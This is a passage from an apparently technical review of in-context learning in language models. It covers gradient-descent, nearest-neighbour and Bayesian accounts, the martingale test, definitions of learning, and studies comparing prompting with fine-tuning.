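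Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on four classification datasets, using up to eight examples. Prompting was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy on news articles and 49% on film reviews, and it took 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%. The ten most probable tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders.

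These results are evidence against the claim that prompting works like fine-tuning the whole model. The token comparison is less informative than it appears, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also overlapped little with one another. The original theory concerns a small model implicit in the activations, and the researchers could test only a few guesses about which weights might correspond to it.

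### Softmax attention and nearest neighbours

Standard attention uses softmax, which exponentiates each score $s$. For small $s$, $e^s$ is roughly $1+s$, so a softmax head adds an unwanted constant to each dot product. A second head can subtract this constant, and von Oswald and colleagues found this pattern in the weights of a trained two-head layer. That layer still matched gradient descent less closely than linear attention did.

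Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, give a more natural interpretation for classification. They assume that all inputs have length one and write each label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A softmax layer can then compute the class logits as

$$c\,\sum_i y_i\,\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot x_q/\sigma^2}}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the logits and $\sigma$ determines how close an example must be to count as similar. This equals one gradient step for a model that works with similarities between inputs instead of the inputs themselves. The denominator makes the learning rate smaller when many examples lie near the new input. In experiments with five classes and 100 examples per prompt, trained softmax layers used this solution and outperformed linear ones on difficult versions of the task.

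The same formula describes a vote among the examples, weighted by similarity. When $\sigma$ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the most similar example, and the method becomes nearest-neighbour prediction. An induction head closely fits this description. Each earlier position provides an example, with the preceding token as its input and the token at that position as its label, and the head attends to the example whose input matches the current token.

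The sequence A B C A contains three examples: A followed by B, B followed by C, and C followed by A. Starting from zero, one gradient step on these examples raises the logit of B after A by $\eta/3$ and leaves the other tokens' logits at zero. In general, the step raises each token's logit in proportion to how often that token has followed A. Linear attention gives the same result if every token has its own direction in the vector space. Copying is therefore a special case of in-context gradient descent, as von Oswald and colleagues suggested.

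They also found that two-layer models needed a copying step before they could perform regression when inputs and labels were in separate tokens. The first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before performance jumped to that of one step of gradient descent. Previous-token heads do a similar job in language models.

A single gradient descent step from zero weights is mathematically the same as a similarity-weighted vote, so evidence from one layer cannot distinguish gradient descent from nearest neighbours. The two differ only from the second step, when gradient descent uses the remaining errors instead of the original labels. A similarity-weighted vote is enough to explain the finding that long prompts help classification mainly by supplying similar examples.

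### Context as a change to the MLP weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a more general claim. They show that removing the context and changing the MLP's first weight matrix can leave a transformer block's output exactly the same. Let $a$ be the attention output for the current token without the context, and $a+\delta$ the output with it. If $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, the required change is

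$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

provided that $a$ is not zero. Multiplying this by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so $(W+\Delta W)a=W(a+\delta)$. The update has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and it is the smallest change that works.

For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

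Then $W\delta$ is (5, 2) and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is 2, which gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2.5\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}8\\3\end{pmatrix}=W(a+\delta)$$

For standard transformers, which have a residual stream, the exact result includes an added vector as well as the matrix change. Dherin and colleagues tested this version in a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

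The model never performs this weight change, and its effect disappears once the context is removed. The change also depends on the current token. For a token with $a=(1,-1)$, the update above has no effect, so the same context would require a different matrix for that token. In a small regression model, a single fixed update could approximate the effect of a context on new inputs if the researchers fitted it to enough other inputs (up to 100 in their test).

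The equivalence alone explains little about learning, because it also holds for a network with random weights and for a context of nonsense. Everything useful about the context is already in $\delta$, which the attention layer computes. If an induction head copies "quill", for example, its output is part of $\delta$. The formula does not explain why $\delta$ improves a prediction.

Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as gradient descent, with one step for each context token. They acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written this way, because one can always define a loss whose gradient equals the next change. Their experiments are more informative. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit updates lowered the error in much the same way as fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples, and pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the updates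 in that model do something like learning, but the model was trained for the task, as in the earlier regression studies.

### Inferring a hidden concept

Bayesian accounts describe what a model predicts without specifying the circuit. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a biography, which determines how the text continues. To predict well, a model must work out the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it averages over the possible concepts:

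$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}P(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\,P(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

(The original uses an integral, which also covers continuous concepts.) In the paper's example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The first two statements suggest biographies, which often give a nationality after a name, so "Polish" becomes likely.

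Such a prompt is still unlike a real biography, because it jumps from one person to the next. Xie and colleagues proved that the model nevertheless reaches the best possible accuracy with enough examples if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural jumps can take away. For each wrong concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\Vert\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

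The left side adds up the evidence from the $k$ tokens of an example for the true concept $\theta^*$ over $\theta$, and the right side bounds the error from the separator and the start of a new example. Suppose each example favours the true concept by a factor of 10 on average, and the transition between examples reduces this by at most a factor of 4. The net factor is at least 2.5 per example, or about 9,500 after ten examples. If the transition could reduce it by a factor of 20, the theorem would give no guarantee.

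This account helps explain why random labels often reduce accuracy only slightly. The inputs themselves contain evidence about the concept, and in Xie and colleagues' theory, longer examples help even when the concepts are hard to distinguish. The theory assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the prompt's concept appears in that data.

The Bayesian theory was tested by training small models on artificial documents with hidden concepts. Transformers and LSTMs both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the concept structure in the training data. Because LSTMs have no attention, their success shows that Bayesian behaviour doesn't require it. Larger models also learned better from the prompt even when training loss was the same, which a theory based only on the training data cannot explain.

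A Bayesian model also learns its task quickly. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a later analysis in which the error from having to identify one of $N$ components is at most $\log(N)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the context length. For 1,000 components and 500 tokens, the bound is only 0.014.

Some of the small transformers trained on Markov chains identified the stored chain much as Xie and colleagues propose. An induction circuit can also produce the add-alpha estimate, which is Bayesian. Copying and Bayesian inference are therefore compatible, because copying is a computation whose output can meet the Bayesian standard.

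Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for the inferred concept inside Llama-3-8B. They corrupted prompts so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation, then restored part of the residual stream from an intact prompt. Restoring 68–73 of its 4,096 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the others recovered none. Inserting the same dimensions from a prompt with a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation. A small part of the model's state therefore carries much of the task information. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show how the model computes this information, so the result fits a Bayesian estimate, a regression and a function vector equally well.

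### The martingale test

Bayesian inference also makes a prediction that researchers can test without opening the model. Suppose the order of the data doesn't matter, as with repeated tosses of a coin. After $n$ observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

for every $k$. This is the martingale property. A predictor that invents the next few tosses and adds them to its data should, on average, make the same prediction as before, because it has learned nothing new.

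After six heads and four tails, for instance, the add-alpha estimate with $\alpha=1$ gives heads a probability of 7/12. If the predictor generates another head, the estimate rises to 8/13, and if it generates a tail, the estimate falls to 7/13. The average is (7/12)(8/13) + (5/12)(7/13), which is again 7/12.

Some copying mechanisms fail this test. Suppose A has been followed by B six times and by C four times, and an induction head with a copying strength of 10 raises their logits by 6 and 4. Ignoring other tokens, B gets a probability of 0.88. If the model samples a successor of A and adds it to the text, the probability of B after the next A averages 0.91. The head exaggerates the observed frequencies, and feeding its predictions back in increases the exaggeration. Strict counting passes the test, so passing does not show that a predictor uses a sensible prior.

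In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4. They gave the models random data, had them generate more, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model.

| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses, 50 observed and 25 generated | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
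| Coin tosses, 50 observed and 100 generated | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution, 100 observed and 50 generated | All models clearly failed except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses in words, 80 observed and 40 generated | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models reported, both deviated |

As the models saw more tosses of a fair coin, their uncertainty about it shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and at close to that rate in Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model. Instruction tuning may be why GPT-3's successors did worse.

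Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results are good evidence against exact Bayesian inference for data whose order doesn't matter, at least in the older models they tested. Long generated sequences are a harsh test because small lapses accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of departing from the task at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. For this reason, the researchers relied partly on short sequences, and the models failed on normally distributed numbers in those too.

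The test does not refute Xie and colleagues' theory. Token order matters in their documents, so a perfect Bayesian predictor trained on them could reasonably respond to the order of examples. A language model has also seen many lists in which order matters, and it may give some weight to the possibility that order matters even when the prompt describes random tosses. *AutoElicit* (2024) tests for Bayesian inference separately for each task, which seems more useful than seeking one answer for all prompts.

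### Predictions that differ between the accounts

Sensitivity to order cannot decide between these theories, because it counts equally against gradient descent on the whole set of examples, Bayesian inference that ignores order, and a vote based only on similarity. Numerical predictions can distinguish them better. The table shows what several procedures predict for an input of 3, using either both examples from the start of the section (inputs 1 and 2, labels 2 and 4) or only the first.

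| Procedure | Both examples | First example only |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 4 | 2 |
| One gradient step, learning rate 0.2 | 3 | 1.2 |
| One gradient step, learning rate 1/3 | 5 | 2 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian regression | 5 | 3 |

The Bayesian row uses a slope centred on zero with a variance of 1, and label noise that also has a variance of 1. With both examples, its prediction equals that of a gradient step at a learning rate of 1/3. With one example, the prediction from that gradient step equals the nearest neighbour's instead. Different algorithms can therefore give the same prediction on a single prompt, so a useful test has to vary the number of examples, their spacing and the noise.

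Researchers could also examine the model's internal values. After one gradient step, the construction replaces the labels 2 and 4 with the errors 1 and 2, while a copying circuit needs the original labels until the final lookup. If researchers found such errors in a language model's middle layers and showed that changing them alters the answer as the theory predicts, that would be much stronger evidence for gradient descent than similar accuracy. The errors at each example could depend only on that example and earlier ones.

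## Whether in-context learning is learning

A model could carry out a learning algorithm perfectly in a forward pass and still retain nothing once the prompt is gone. Whether that counts as learning depends partly on the definition, and researchers use several. They also disagree about facts, such as how far a model can go beyond the rules in its training data.

### Three definitions of learning

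Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) defines a program as learning from experience if its performance at a task, by some chosen measure, improves with that experience. Computer scientists often quote this definition, which is broad enough to include Kuhn's cache of recent words, even though the cache only counts words.

Learning theorists usually require generalisation to new cases. In the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner receives examples labelled by an unknown rule $c$ and settles on a guess $h$. The examples come from a distribution $P$, and the guess has to be accurate on new cases from the same distribution:

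$$\Pr\bigl[\operatorname{err}_P(h)\le\epsilon\bigr]\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \operatorname{err}_P(h)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl[h(x)\neq c(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate one is willing to accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that an unlucky sample misleads the learner. The number of examples needed depends on how many rules the learner has to consider. If the true rule is on a finite list $H$, and the learner picks any listed rule that fits all the examples, then

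$$m\ge\frac1\epsilon\left(\ln\lvert H\rvert+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples are enough. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, that means 100 examples for a list of 1,000 rules and 53 for a list of ten. Knowing in advance which rules are likely therefore saves examples.

Some psychological theories also require learning to last. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) compares several theories from psychology and education and notes that cognitive theories also measure retention. Information theories of learning require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after any length of time. De Wynter leaves information theories out of the comparison because in-context learning does not meet that requirement. The choice of definition can therefore largely determine whether in-context learning counts as learning.

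The table applies the three definitions to two cases. In one, a model completes "Branquill" after seeing the name once. In the other, the model sees pairs of numbers labeled "Baz" if their sum is above 100 and "Rud" otherwise, and has to label new pairs without being told the rule.

| Definition | Copying "Branquill" | Inferring the Baz–Rud rule |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement with experience | Met, because the loss on the name falls | Met if accuracy rises with more examples |
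| Generalisation (PAC) | Hardly applies, because there is one fact and no range of new cases | Met if accuracy on new pairs is high enough |
| Lasting change | Not met once the prompt is gone | Not met once the prompt is gone |

Copying generalises in one respect, since the same circuit completes any repeated name, but the model gets only the name itself from the prompt.

### Learning to learn

The simplest argument for calling the process learning is that the model's behaviour adapts to information it cannot have stored. For example, a model can translate Kalamang from supplied materials or tell apart two people's private messages.

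A second argument treats training as learning to learn, or metalearning. If every training prompt contains examples of a different function, training can reduce the loss only by storing in the weights a procedure for working out functions from examples. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on linear functions of 20 numbers, drawing new coefficients for each prompt. With its weights frozen, the model then predicted unseen functions about as accurately as least squares, the best possible estimator for that task. They concluded that the model had encoded an effective learning algorithm, at least for prompts like those in training.

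*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) uses the same idea to compare two kinds of learning in one network. After metalearning, the network faces new tasks either with frozen weights, so that any improvement must come from the examples in its context, or with weights that change after each error. On this view, both processes are forms of learning that work at different speeds, and slow changes to the weights produce a network that can adapt quickly without further weight changes.

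Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analyze in-context learning in the PAC (probably approximately correct) framework. They assume that the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. Training fits the model to this text, and the model's weights then stay fixed while the prompt supplies examples. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the model can learn the hidden tasks efficiently from those examples, even though a string of worked examples looks very different from ordinary training text.

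### The objection that nothing lasts

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models do not learn as people and animals do, because they learn from training data in a special phase and not from experience during normal use. Behrouz and colleagues make a similar point when they compare the models' condition to amnesia. A model can use the name "Branquill" for the rest of a conversation, but it has to be given the name again in the next one.

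One possible reply is that the model's state changes even though its weights are fixed, since the KV cache grows with every token. The implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues derive also supports this reply. But neither change outlasts the context, so the reply answers only the objection that nothing changes inside the model.

A better reply concerns larger systems built around a model. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the context window as a short-term memory buffer, which developers can supplement with files or databases. One of their examples is Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play *Minecraft*. It writes code for new skills, checks that the code works and saves it in a library for later use. The system retains these skills, although GPT-4's weights never change. Sutton's objection still applies to the model itself,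 which has to process the saved material again each time.

The philosophers Millière and Buckner also warn against the "Re-description Fallacy". Describing a language model as a next-token predictor or a series of matrix multiplications is accurate, but it cannot settle a dispute about which causal mechanisms produce the model's behaviour. Their warning is about language models in general, but here it applies equally to the argument that a model cannot be learning because it is "only" predicting tokens and the argument that it must be learning because someone can write its forward pass as a weight update.

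### The objection that training did the learning

Another objection is that the prompt only selects something the model already has. Wies and colleagues conclude from their theory that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. The formula for the number of examples shows why identifying and learning are hard to separate. If training has cut the list of plausible rules from 1,000 to ten, the prompt needs fewer examples, but choosing correctly among the ten still counts as learning under the PAC definition.

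Every learner also gets its learning procedure from somewhere. Engineers give neural networks gradient descent, and evolution gave animals the means to form memories. Linear regression can only fit a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, yet statisticians say that it learns the slope from data. So the fact that a language model got its procedure from training is a weak reason to deny that it learns when it uses that procedure.

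The objection is stronger if the model can choose only among a few complete answers. A model that recognises English-to-French translation from three examples has identified a skill it already had. In the regression task, the coefficients can take infinitely many values, so the model has to work them out from the prompt. *Illusion or Algorithm?* describes a similar division among researchers, some of whom attribute in-context learning to memorising vast amounts of data and others to an algorithm that works on symbols. Tasks vary in how much the model must work out from the prompt, so the same model could do both.

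### De Wynter's test of generalisation

De Wynter argues that in-context learning is a form of learning under a modified PAC definition, then tests how robust it is. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples per prompt and about 1.89 million predictions per model. The data were mostly strings of arbitrary symbols, so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge of language. Eight tasks required a yes-or-no answer, and 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would be expected to score at most about 95%.

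The table shows the average accuracy of the models with the best type of prompt for each task. For five tasks, de Wynter also trained conventional methods such as decision trees.

| Task | Language models | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find "abcabb" in a string | 94% | 87% |
| Check that a path visits every point of a network once | 89% | – |
| Check a vending machine's final balance | 81% | 84% |
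| Decide if a string has an even number of zeros | 80% | 95% |
| Check the missing moves in a maze | 77% | – |
| Check a series of operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 72% |
| Check a complete route through a maze | 63% | – |
| Decide if one string is the reverse of another | 61% | 72% |
| Calculate a vending machine's final balance | 16% | – |

(The figures for paths, stacks and reversed strings leave out Mixtral, whose prompts ran out of room.)

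When random words replaced the instructions, accuracy was poor with few examples but usually came close to its normal level with 50 to 100. Accuracy reached 92% in the task of finding "abcabb". Random words cannot identify the task, so the models clearly learned something from the examples.

To test generalisation, de Wynter changed the probabilities used to generate the strings, producing four increasingly unfamiliar test sets besides the familiar one. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 per step. If that figure is in percentage points, as the spread of the results suggests, the total drop was only about 2.4 points. Accuracy fell further when prompts included worked reasoning steps, by about 5.6 points on average and 11 for GPT-4o. These averages include many results near chance, which had little room to fall, so they may understate the drop on tasks that the models had learned.

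De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust form of it, and attributes the weakness to how models process examples while predicting one token at a time. In another, milder version of the abstract, de Wynter calls it an effective but limited way to learn.

### Whether de Wynter's conclusion follows

Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends partly on the definition. De Wynter requires a learner to do well on any new distribution $Q$ and describes this as a rewording of Valiant's PAC framework, but it is much stricter, because Valiant's guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the examples. Suppose the rule is "50 or above" and a learner settles on "52 or above". The learner is wrong 2% of the time on whole numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 99, but always wrong if $Q$ contains only 50 and 51. Any learner that makes even one mistake fails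 for some $Q$, so failure under a shifted distribution does not show that a model has failed to learn in the PAC sense.

The conventional methods also became less accurate on the unfamiliar test sets in every task except the one about zeros, yet people still describe decision trees as learning. These methods had 2,000 training examples, 20 times as many as the longest prompts, so their higher scores on some tasks are weak evidence of which method learns better from the same data.

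The unfamiliar strings were often longer too. Their average length grew from 86 to 567 characters in the reversal task, and from 40 to 179 in the search for "abcabb". A model may have inferred the rule and still fail to apply it to a long string, especially if it has to answer immediately. Millière and Buckner discuss this distinction between competence and performance, and point out that errors do not always prove a system lacks an ability.

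When prompts included reasoning steps, some answers on the longer strings were probably cut off. The worked examples in the search task use about 20 tokens per character, and the models could write at most 1,024 tokens, enough for about 50 characters. De Wynter excluded some failures caused by token limits from the averages, but counted answers in the wrong format as errors. Excluding those answers raises average accuracy with reasoning steps from 46% to 56% and makes the decline on unfamiliar strings hard to see.

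Another result shows that average accuracy is weak evidence about learning. When every example in the prompt had the same label and there were no instructions, GPT-4o averaged 48%, compared with 47% when the examples had both labels. Examples with a single label cannot show what distinguishes one class from the other, so the similar averages do not show that the model inferred the rule in either condition. The peak accuracies and the results with nonsense instructions are better evidence.

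The study supports the narrower conclusion that these four models, answering in a single call, learned some rules over unfamiliar symbols well and others badly, and often needed 50 or more examples. It does not show that predicting one token at a time is the cause, because it did not compare them with models that work differently. De Wynter also excluded reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and expected them to do better. The models tested are now at least two years old.

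### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A direct comparison with fine-tuning avoids some of these problems, because fine-tuning counts as learning by all three definitions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemini 1.5 Flash fine-tuned on a set of statements with the same model given those statements in its prompt.

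One set described fictional celebrities, for example by naming the director of an invented film. In the statements of interest, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was close to 100% with the statements in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model scored below chance because it had learned which names tend to come last. The training set also described other celebrities in both orders, so some of their names had appeared at the end of a statement. The model always favored those names, whatever the description, and this led it away from the right answer.

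Literal match-and-copy cannot explain why prompting works here. An induction head that finds the earlier description would copy what came after it, but the right name came before it, so the model must have used the statement more flexibly.

The advantage of prompting was smaller on other material, as the table shows.

| Material | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons between invented things | Reverse the comparison | Prompting moderately better |
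| 69 logical arguments about invented things | Draw the conclusion | Prompting much better |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 renamed animals and objects | Reversals and inferences | Prompting better |
| The same articles | Infer the properties of a category from its parent category alone | Almost no advantage |

Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals in the articles, perhaps because related facts supported the right answer. Prompting also lost much of its advantage when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. With a smaller version of Gemini, fine-tuning did better than prompting on some tests, including logical inferences. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, so the size of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning may differ in other models.

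They then combined the two methods. A model given the training statements in its prompt wrote out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and the researchers added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat prompting in many tests. The added sentences made existing facts about the invented world easier to use without introducing new ones. The procedure also made temporary inferences last, which answers the objection about retention for any system that includes this step.

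### Similar accuracy and different habits

Fine-tuning does not always generalise worse than in-context learning. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a task like the Baz–Rud example. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a straight line divided the grid of 10,000 pairs into two classes. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B up to 200 examples per class, together about 4% of the grid, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They used the same examples in the same order for both methods and tested every pair on the grid.

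The two methods reached similar accuracy at similar speeds but made different errors. When learning from a prompt, the model tended to give a pair the same label as examples that shared one of its numbers. It also tended to put the boundary near the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger. Both habits make some boundaries easier to learn than others. The model placed a 30-degree boundary at too steep an angle and a 60-degree boundary at too shallow an angle. Fine-tuning also worked better for some angles, but its bias towards the diagonal was weaker.

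The order of the examples could matter even more than these habits. When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt, the model gave every new pair the label that came next in the sequence, even if the pair's correct label was in the prompt. A copying mechanism that tracks only the labels would do the same, since the label after "Rud" had always been "Baz". The effect weakened or disappeared with longer repeating patterns. By the PAC definition, the model learned the rule from randomly ordered examples but not from alternating ones, although both prompts contained enough information to learn it.

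Inside the network, fine-tuning pushed the inputs into two opposite clusters, one for each label. Prompting preserved more of the differences between individual inputs. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-8B. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that this loss of detail may explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises poorly, but their evidence is only correlational. They also conclude that prompting is better described as relying on expectations from training than as literal gradient descent.

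These results are evidence against treating in-context learning as a weaker form of fine-tuning. Either method can generalise better, depending on the material. A model makes fuller use of a few related facts when they are in its prompt, but fine-tuning lets it retain what it learned after the examples are gone.

### Questions an experiment could answer

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "learning" means. Researchers who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether a temporary change counts as learning, or whether choosing among familiar rules does. No experiment can settle that, and the practical consequences do not depend on it. For example, Olsson and colleagues note that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context. This is a concern even if the change disappears when the conversation ends.

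An ordinary model with fixed weights retains nothing once its context is cleared, and this needs no experiment to establish either. The model gives every answer the same probability as it did before the context, and it needs just as many examples the second time, whereas people often relearn a forgotten list of words faster. Researchers can still measure how long information remains usable within a context. Lampinen and colleagues saw signs of interference as prompts grew longer. Partly for this reason, they included only an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets, which repeated some facts.

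Transfer is easier to test. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, with rules such as turning $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep", and further rules for products. They gave the model examples of some combinations of expressions and had it rewrite others. With few examples, prompting did better than fine-tuning, and both methods handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones. But the score measured overlap with the correct text, so partly wrong answers could earn credit. As the number of examples grew, prompting improved little, whereas fine-tuning kept improving.

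The hardest of these questions is whether a model can acquire a rule absent from its training. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on some kinds of mathematical function and tested it on others. The model behaved as if it were fitting a function of a kind it had seen in training to the new examples. When training had covered several kinds, the model tended to use whichever gave the lowest error on the test prompt.

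To illustrate such a limit, suppose a model was trained only on straight lines and is then given the squares of 1, 2 and 3 in a prompt. The best-fitting line is $y=4x-10/3$, which predicts about 12.7 for an input of 4. A model that had learned the squaring rule would answer 16. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that their model would answer closer to 12.7. The same test could reveal exceptions in larger models.

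Outsiders cannot run this test cleanly on commercial models because they do not know which rules the training data contained. Even with full access to the data, they would have to decide what counts as a new rule. Squaring a number is multiplication, so a model that can already multiply might only need to work out from the prompt that both factors are the same. An experiment could withhold an operation from training, then test the model on rules that need it and on new combinations of familiar operations. If the model succeeded only on the new combinations, that would show that it can combine operations it already knows, but not that it can learn a new one from the prompt.
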